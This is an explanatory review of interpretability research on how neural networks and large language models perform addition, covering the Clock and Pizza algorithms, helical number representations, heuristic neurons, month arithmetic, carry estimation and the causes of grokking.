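Fixed attention changes more than the MLP's job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both trained to add modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings. From the embeddings alone, they appeared to represent numbers in the same way. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network ran the Clock, while the fixed-attention network ran the Pizza. For one frequency, the two algorithms give candidate *c* these scores:

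Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock adds the two angles, which gives another point on the rim of the circle. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then determines which "slice" contains it. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the average's distance from the centre. If *a* and *b* are close together on the circle, their average lies near the rim and its direction is clear. If they are almost opposite, the average lies near the centre, where all the slices meet and its direction is harder to tell.

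One of the original network's frequencies is *k* = 14. At this frequency, modulo 113, the numbers 54 and 50 are 56/113 of a turn apart, which is almost half a turn, so the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is only 0.014. If the network ran the Pizza algorithm, this frequency would carry almost no information about 54 + 50, or about the sum of any other pair that differs by 4. The table compares the two algorithms for this pair, assuming that each frequency has equal weight.

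| Frequency | Score of the right answer, Clock | Score of the right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| k = 35 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| k = 41 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| k = 42 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| k = 52 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 5.00 | 1.82 |

The right answer, 104, still scores highest under the Pizza, but the wrong answer 4 scores only about 0.25 lower. Under the Clock, every wrong answer scores at least 2.41 below the right one. Removing frequency 14 lowers the right answer's score by a fifth under the Clock, but by less than 1% under the Pizza. A researcher who knew only the five frequencies could not predict which of these results would occur.

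Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart, including one that measured how the scores respond to small changes in each number's embedding. The Clock multiplies coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, so the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, and the same change to each generally has different effects. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the same change to either should have the same effect. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard network 33.36%.

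Another test measured how much the right answer's score depends on a − b, the difference between the numbers. The index runs from 0, when the difference explains all the variation in the score, to 1, when it explains none. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

They also removed everything from the embedding except one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With a single circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

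A researcher who compared only the final scores of Yip and colleagues' fixed-attention network with the Clock and Pizza formulas would have picked the wrong algorithm for its main frequencies. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete scores, the Clock explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza 86%. They traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron at twice its main frequency, such as 24 alongside 12. This wave contributes most to the right answer where the Pizza factor is close to zero, so it compensates for the Pizza's small contribution there. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but thought them unimportant because accuracy stayed at 99.7% without them. The two findings are compatible because a wave can change the scores a lot without changing which candidate comes first.

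The choice of algorithm depends on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied attention from fixed to standard across networks and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher attention strength, and one very wide network used Pizza even with standard attention. The algorithm can also change during training. In one standard network, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared.

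Even the circles were less common than the earlier work suggested. Zhong and colleagues classed an embedding as circular only if its main directions matched pure waves almost perfectly. By this criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs were circular, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these models for future work.

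### One algorithm or several?

Later researchers have questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

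A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups. At frequency 14, the numbers 11, 19, 27, 35 and 43 are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron might be active whenever the answer is in that neighbourhood. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different neighbourhoods, and the right answer is the number that is in all of them. They predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fitted this prediction closely.

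This unification is highly abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the neurons' features very differently. Two implementations of the same procedure can still respond differently when a researcher removes a frequency.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They conclude that two trained networks published by Zhong's team, a supposed Clock and a Pizza, run the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the neurons at each frequency in these and other networks. In both of the published networks, more than 99% of the variance in these inputs lay in two dimensions, and the inputs filled a disc, as averages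 of two points on a circle would, instead of lying on the rim. The neurons' outputs were also strongest in both when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had linked to the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the final scores depend on *a* − *b* in both networks.

Some evidence conflicts with this conclusion. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the score of the right answer depended far less on a − b in the standard network than in the fixed-attention one, and the effects of changing each number's embedding were much less alike. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that form products of waves, which plain averaging would not do. The new result makes it doubtful that standard networks run the pure Clock, but it is weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same, because networks with similar neuron activity can still produce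 scores with different patterns.

The same waves can also support a method that matches neither of Zhong and colleagues' descriptions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers networks in which each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and replaces negative results with zero. The two waves have independent random phases, and the output phase is the sum of those phases. The paper proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Such a network never multiplies its inputs directly, yet unlike the Pizza's, its average score doesn't depend on *a* − *b*, because the two phases are independent.

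*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise explains the network's answers through many neurons whose individual errors cancel. It compares them to biased voters who reach the right answer by majority, and its neurons show the same phase doubling that Yip and colleagues found. However, Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training doesn't always push a lone neuron towards a single frequency. A lone neuron is very different from a working network, but the result means researchers have to check for single-frequency features instead of assuming them.

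Even the features are not fully understood. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network uses is about half the modulus when it has one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, but that adding an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful. They don't know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

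## Do large language models add numbers the same way?

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where 50 + 90 makes 140 and nothing wraps around at 113, so they may have no use for circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in three open models with six to eight billion weights each: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models treat each of these numbers and answers as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step, as the toy network does.

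### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10 numbers. (In the toy network, frequency 14 corresponds to a period of 113/14, or about 8.) A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. The activations also changed steadily with the size of the number up to 99, then shifted sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

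A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, where the direction you face repeats with every turn but your height keeps increasing. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for one line combined with four circles. Their fourth circle has a period of 100, which they chose partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The helix describes each number *a* by nine quantities:

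*a*, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Take the sum 36 + 59. On the circle of period 10, the number 36 sits at 6/10 of a turn and 59 at 9/10. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the point shared by all numbers ending in 5. The circle of period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the circle of period 5 that it is a multiple of 5. On the circle of period 100, the answer sits at 95/100 of a turn. If the model scored candidates as the toy network does, with equal weight for each circle, four of the candidates would get these scores:

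| Period | 95 (correct) | 94 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 4.00 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

The candidate 195 matches the right answer, 95, on all four circles because their periods all divide 100, so only the line can rule it out. This never happens in the toy network because 113 is prime. The candidate 94 is easy to reject, but 85 is harder because it differs from 95 on only one circle.

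GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The final scores most often rose and fell with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also scored highly. The scores also tended to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers were more common than high ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but the answers that were 10 too low didn't come mostly from problems where the last digits add up to 10 or more.

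These waves could be present without the model using them, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a patching test. They recorded GPT-J's activation for the first number in a sum, then ran the model on a sum with a different first number. They inserted a reconstruction of the recorded activation, built from the helix alone, into this second run and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the helix reconstruction raised the score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the full recorded activation. A reconstruction from the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and one from a ninth-degree polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

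The helix doesn't capture everything about how GPT-J represents numbers. The nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix for dividing by 5 (dropping the remainder), multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The evidence for the helix is therefore strongest for addition and subtraction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that representing numbers on circles makes a model's addition less sensitive to small errors. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions along the line. For sums of up to about 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error on the line turns 94 into 95 because they are close together, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

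### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide GPT-J's addition into four stages.

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

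They located the important parts by patching. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Of these 20, 11 mainly move the helices for *a* and *b*, 5 pass the sum's helix on to the output, and 4 do some of both. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching them all.

The researchers then kept about 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, and replaced the output of each of the rest with its average. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. They also described the input to each neuron they kept with a formula combining linear and periodic functions of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the neurons' original performance. The same kind of replacement barely reduced the performance of the toy network.

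Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs turn the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles, but could not isolate this computation. The original account of the toy network had a similar gap.

The gap matters more in GPT-J because identifying the algorithm depends on filling it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock because a helix for the sum appears at the last token and affects the answer. But the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in *a* + *b*, and so would many other methods that work with circles. Telling them apart would take tests like those in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock might be only one of several methods a model uses.

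They have particular doubts about Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three. Its input numbers lie on a helix that affects its answers, but the helix for the sum had less influence than in the other models. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because it has gated MLPs. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, after passing one of them through a smooth cut-off. In principle, it could multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b* almost directly, which the toy network's neurons could not do.

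### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed evidence for such waves in a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for the possible answers, as if that output alone determined the model's prediction, and looked for waves in the scores.

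For 15 + 93, some outputs favoured all numbers near 108, while others favoured numbers with the right remainder. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A long wave is good for estimating size, but its peak is too broad to separate 108 from 107. A short wave separates them easily but also peaks at many distant numbers.

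Zhou and colleagues tested this division by filtering out the waves. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal. The intact model's accuracy was 99.7%. Long waves here are those with periods above about 10.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 while getting the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. So in this model the MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer, and attention contributed more to finding its remainder. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the important attention heads only moved information and that the MLPs did the adding. The two studies used different models and tests, and one of the models had extra training in arithmetic,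 so we can't tell from them whether the roles of attention and MLPs vary between models.

Zhou and colleagues also tested where the waves come from. When they trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy without developing the short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% from random starting weights, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they copied its number embeddings from the pretrained model and held them fixed. The waves evidently came from pretraining on text, and they made addition easier to learn.

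The toy network, by contrast, developed its waves when trained only on sums. A plausible reason is that a model can learn ordinary addition fairly well from the size of the numbers alone, while size is little help in modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also finds that the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether waves emerge in models trained on addition from scratch. Zhou and colleagues' models, which did not develop waves, might therefore have developed them if the numbers had been split differently.

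Zhou and colleagues also looked at closed models, whose activations they could not inspect. All the errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. They take this as a sign that these models use similar waves, but the evidence is weak because any method that finds the last digit separately from the rest of the number would make the same kind of error.

### A bag of heuristics

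In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argue that the models combine many simple rules rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising the answers. This conclusion seems incompatible with the Clock.

They first patched MLPs and attention heads to find the circuit for arithmetic. When they replaced the activations of every other part of Llama3-8B with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last token from layer 16 onwards, which suggested that the later MLPs compute it. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic.

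The researchers then plotted the activation of each important neuron for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed recognisable patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output weights favoured the numbers in that range. It therefore contributes to the right answer for 226 − 68, which is 158. Suppose some other neurons favour answers ending in 8, and others favour answers between 140 and 160. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so together the neurons can produce a precise answer even though each rule alone leaves many candidates.

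Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a given sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules.

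The sums the model got wrong had slightly more neurons with a matching rule than the sums it got right, but these neurons contributed less to the right answer in total. Some did not respond when their rule applied, and others only weakly supported the right answer. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the same rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

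Nikankin and colleagues admit that they chose the categories by looking for patterns that people recognise. A neuron can match a rule on most inputs even when that rule isn't the best description of the neuron. Nikankin and colleagues think Zhou and colleagues' waves are real but only part of a more complicated mechanism.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They replaced its MLPs with a learned dictionary of features, much like a sparse autoencoder, and calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. To work out what a feature stood for, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

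For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. In one, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The model appears to have memorized the one-digit addition table, as many people do, but it did not carry a 1 to the tens the way people do on paper. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output described carrying the 1, which did not match its actual computation.

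The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In academic citations, for example, it helped to predict the year of publication. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The model therefore uses the same arithmetic in different contexts. How it recognises that a context calls for addition remains unexplained.

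### Waves, rules or lookup tables?

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a rule, but its activity also repeats every 10 numbers, so a Fourier transform would show a wave of period 10. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would appear as part of a long wave. The toy network also looks like a bag of heuristics if one examines its neurons individually, as in McCracken and colleagues' account of overlapping neighbourhoods.

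The methods also influence what researchers find. Fitting waves will reveal waves if they are there, and a person sorting plots by eye will find rules that people can name. A dictionary that represents activations with few active features tends to split a circle into separate pieces, such as "ends in 5" and "ends in 6".

The lookup table and the rotation might describe the same neurons. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas, an early neuron in GPT-J receives a sum of waves in *a* and waves in *b*. Suppose that the wave in *a* peaks at numbers ending in 6 and the wave in *b* at numbers ending in 9. The neuron's input is then greatest when *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, as an entry for 6 plus 9 in an addition table would require. A set of such neurons could convert two circles into one, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain, without any of them rotating anything.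 Nobody has shown that GPT-J works this way.

Some differences remain. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas recovered about 75% of the performance, so a good deal of the behaviour may be irregular. If the mechanism were an orderly sum of waves, a formula with a few waves should predict how strongly every neuron responds to every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B have patterns unlike those in GPT-J. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that principled mechanisms and shallow heuristics coexist in one model, and the evidence on addition fits this view better than a single clean algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats recent accounts as complementary and considers a unified explanation an open problem.

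### Months, weekdays and hours

Modular addition comes up in the ordinary text that language models process. For example, "six months after August" is February, because months start again after 12. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, unlike the toy network, it does not add by rotation.

The researchers gave the model questions about months, weekdays and hours. With offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. They then searched each layer for a small set of directions holding one variable, such as the starting month, and checked their choice by swapping the activation along those directions between two prompts. Before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as expected more than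 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result now worked almost perfectly. This MLP therefore combines the starting month with the offset. However, the researchers could not reliably find the answer's position on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

At layer 18, the model had computed the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, since August is the eighth month. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14. Patches from months to addition gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Those answers, such as 114 for 14, were surprisingly common. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the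 hundreds place for such small sums. Circles whose periods all divide 100 would have the same effect, since 14 and 114 are at the same point on each circle.

The sums did use such circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to read waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the same directions to change the sum inside questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should turn the answer from July into June. These edits shifted the answers as intended on all the tasks. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that the waves alone may not fully control the later layers.

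They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons fall into separate groups, each computing the sum on a circle of one period. This is the closest known parallel to the toy network's separate groups of neurons. The finding also makes progress on the step missing from the account of GPT-J, and does so in a model with gated MLPs.

But the parallel concerns ordinary addition in base ten, not modular addition. The model represents the twelve months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add months. It was also surprisingly bad at explicit questions about remainders modulo 7, 12 and 24. A researcher who inferred from the circle of months that the model used the toy network's algorithm would have been wrong. *Convergent Evolution* finds more generally that models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations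 function.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the shared circuit as grounds for trusting Llama-3.1-8B on additions it has never seen, provided that the circuit is active and controls the answer. In questions about months, the circuit often doesn't control the answer. Patching showed that in 63% of the month questions Llama got wrong, such as counting twenty months from October, its middle layers had the right sum, but the model then failed to convert it into a month.

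### Longer numbers, written digit by digit

The helix studies cover numbers that a model reads and writes as single tokens. Other models split numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark give the example of Gemma-2-9B, which would need additional steps to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for such models, because the method people use on paper depends on separating the digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which is about ordinary arithmetic despite its title, identifies different circuits for different digit positions and confirms their role by intervening on them.

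A model that writes the answer from left to right has to produce each digit before it has written the digits that determine the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that final-layer activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and that each cluster divides further by the carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when adding three numbers.

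Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. To calculate this quantity, add up each column to the right of the current digit, then divide the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100 and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

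This rounds down to a carry of 1, and the digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry. But for 121 + 233 + 344 the quantity is 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98, just below the threshold. If the model's estimate had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would exceed 1 about 42% of the time, and the model would write 7 instead of 6 as the first digit. For 1.51, the same noise would produce a wrong carry less than one time in a million.

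Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern, with most of them close to the thresholds. When the model wrote a wrong digit, probes could often recover the correct one from the activation, and a check based on such probes corrected many errors. Most of this evidence concerns the final layer, so it is stronger evidence of how the model stores the carry than of how it computes it. The errors also differed from GPT-J's, in which the last digit was usually right and the tens digit wrong. Qwen3-4B was off by one in whichever digit had an uncertain carry.

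### How much of the toy result carries over?

The toy network and the language models differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

| | Modular-addition network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Ordinary addition, reused for months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Representation | Circles | Circles and a line |
| Periods | Vary from one training run to the next | Mostly 2, 5, 10 and others that suit base ten |
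| Tokens | One per number | One per number or one per digit |
| MLPs | Plain | Plain in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, gated in Llama |
| Method | One circuit | Probably several at once |

The general form of the representation has carried over to large language models. Researchers have found periodic number features in several pretrained models and shown by patching, filtering and steering that these features affect the answers. The periods are also more predictable than in the toy network. There is good reason to look for periods of 2, 5 and 10 in other language models that read a whole number as one token. The helix studies don't support the same expectation for models that read one digit at a time.

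The evidence that language models use the same algorithm is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B has groups of neurons that compute the sum separately for each period, as the toy network does, and combining evidence from long and short waves works much like combining evidence from several key frequencies. But no one has isolated the products of waves that define the Clock in a language model, and the same results could come from a Pizza-like method or a table of digit sums. Some language models add with the help of circles, but it is still a hypothesis that they run the toy network's algorithm, and the evidence is against it for month arithmetic in Llama.

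The research method carried over from the toy network to GPT-J, but less precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark took their idea from the toy network and followed similar steps, including a Fourier transform, causal tests and formulas for individual neurons. At each step they recovered most of the effect. They know which parts of GPT-J do what, which is the third rung of the ladder of knowledge, while the account of the toy network predicts the answer to every sum. The loss of precision would probably be greater for most other behaviours, which don't have addition's short list of inputs or existing mathematics to describe them.

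## Does grokking happen when large language models are trained?

Finding circles in a finished language model doesn't show that the model grokked arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and found that its arithmetic rules built up gradually during training.

### Why small networks grok

Networks that grok are usually trained with weight decay on a small set of examples, each repeated thousands of times. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the delay as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes the answer in a way that also works on new examples. Training continues after both circuits get every training example right, because the loss keeps falling as the right answers get higher scores. Higher scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay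 penalises. In the long run, training therefore favours what the paper calls the more efficient circuit, the one that produces the same scores with smaller weights.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a generalising circuit needs no extra weight for new examples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generalising circuit has a weight penalty of 600 regardless of the number of examples, and the memorising circuit has a penalty of 0.5 per example. With 1,000 examples, the memorising circuit's penalty is 500, so it is more efficient. With 3,830, the number of training pairs in the modular-addition experiment, its penalty is 1,915, so the generalising circuit is more efficient. The penalties are equal at 1,200 examples, which would be the critical dataset size.

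The generalising circuit's greater efficiency explains why the network ends up generalising, but the delay occurs only if that circuit is also learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested both conditions in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths were learned. When both circuits grew at the same speed, performance on unseen examples improved without delay. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

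The theory also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell sharply to almost zero, and this size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. They also expected that training near the critical size might produce a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy, such as 83%.

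The main difficulty for this account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. Others emphasise different causes. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a proposal that networks learn slowly varying patterns first, and that these sometimes fit the training examples but not the test examples. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. Its test accuracy can stay low even after it has almost learned the useful feature, because of what it has picked up from irrelevant ones. The delay on a given task also depends on the training method. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that shortens it more than fiftyfold by amplifying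 the slowly changing part of the weight updates.

### Does a larger model grok more readily?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. Models well above the estimated size needed to memorise their training examples still generalised without delay. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half the table for division modulo 113 has 6,328 entries, each worth 6.85 bits if the answers were random, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise it.

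Song and Ye found that comparing two learning times better predicts the model size at which grokking begins. They measured how long each model took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions, and how long it took to fit an equally large set of random answers, which it could only memorise. Larger models were faster at both, but memorising time fell more steeply with size. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became the faster of the two. Across ten primes, these crossing points were in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking began, but were about 48% larger.

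More data removes the delay again. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements that no model size would grok in all ten of its training runs beyond a modulus of about 168. This was roughly right, as some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. So a large model is more likely to grok than a small one on the same data, but language models also train on far more data.

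A large model may also memorise its training data and never generalise. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, taught small transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with 1,460 weights solved all four, at least at its best point in training. One with 10.63 million weights learned the other 196 expressions but failed on these four. Barron and White then trained the large model for 1.5 million iterations to see whether it would grok. They tested each missing expression ten times, and all 40 answers were wrong.

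This is weak evidence that large models can't grok, because it comes from a single run with four test expressions. Varma and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to expect failure, since memorising 196 answers may be more efficient than any general method. Weight decay was weak too. In the code that Barron and White adapted, each update shrinks the main weights by the learning rate times the weight decay, which in this run was one part in ten million. Over 1.5 million updates, the weights would shrink by only about 14%. The smallest model's success was narrow, since it failed on every sum that included numbers from 10 to 19.

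### Grokking two-step questions

Some researchers have looked for grokking in tasks closer to language. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that combine two facts. A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to say when Barack's wife was born. To answer without writing out the steps, it has to find the "bridge", Michelle, and then look up her year of birth. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers find the bridge, but the later layers haven't learned to look up facts about it. The study therefore used a transformer that applies the same weights at every layer.

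They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and trained the model on all of them, but kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step training questions. They then tested the model on two-step questions about these reserved facts. The model had fitted its training questions by about 100,000 training steps. After another 200,000 steps, the bridge appeared consistently in its middle layers, which He and colleagues checked by converting the activations there into the words they made most likely. The model answered the test questions reliably only after a million steps.

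More training data made this long wait unnecessary. He and colleagues added training questions in which each reserved fact appeared once as the first step and once as the second, always paired with an ordinary fact. The model then answered the test questions by way of the bridge within 300,000 training steps. Even before grokking, it had used the same route for facts that appeared in two-step training questions. This suggests that grokking extended an existing way of reasoning to facts with little training, rather than creating a new one.

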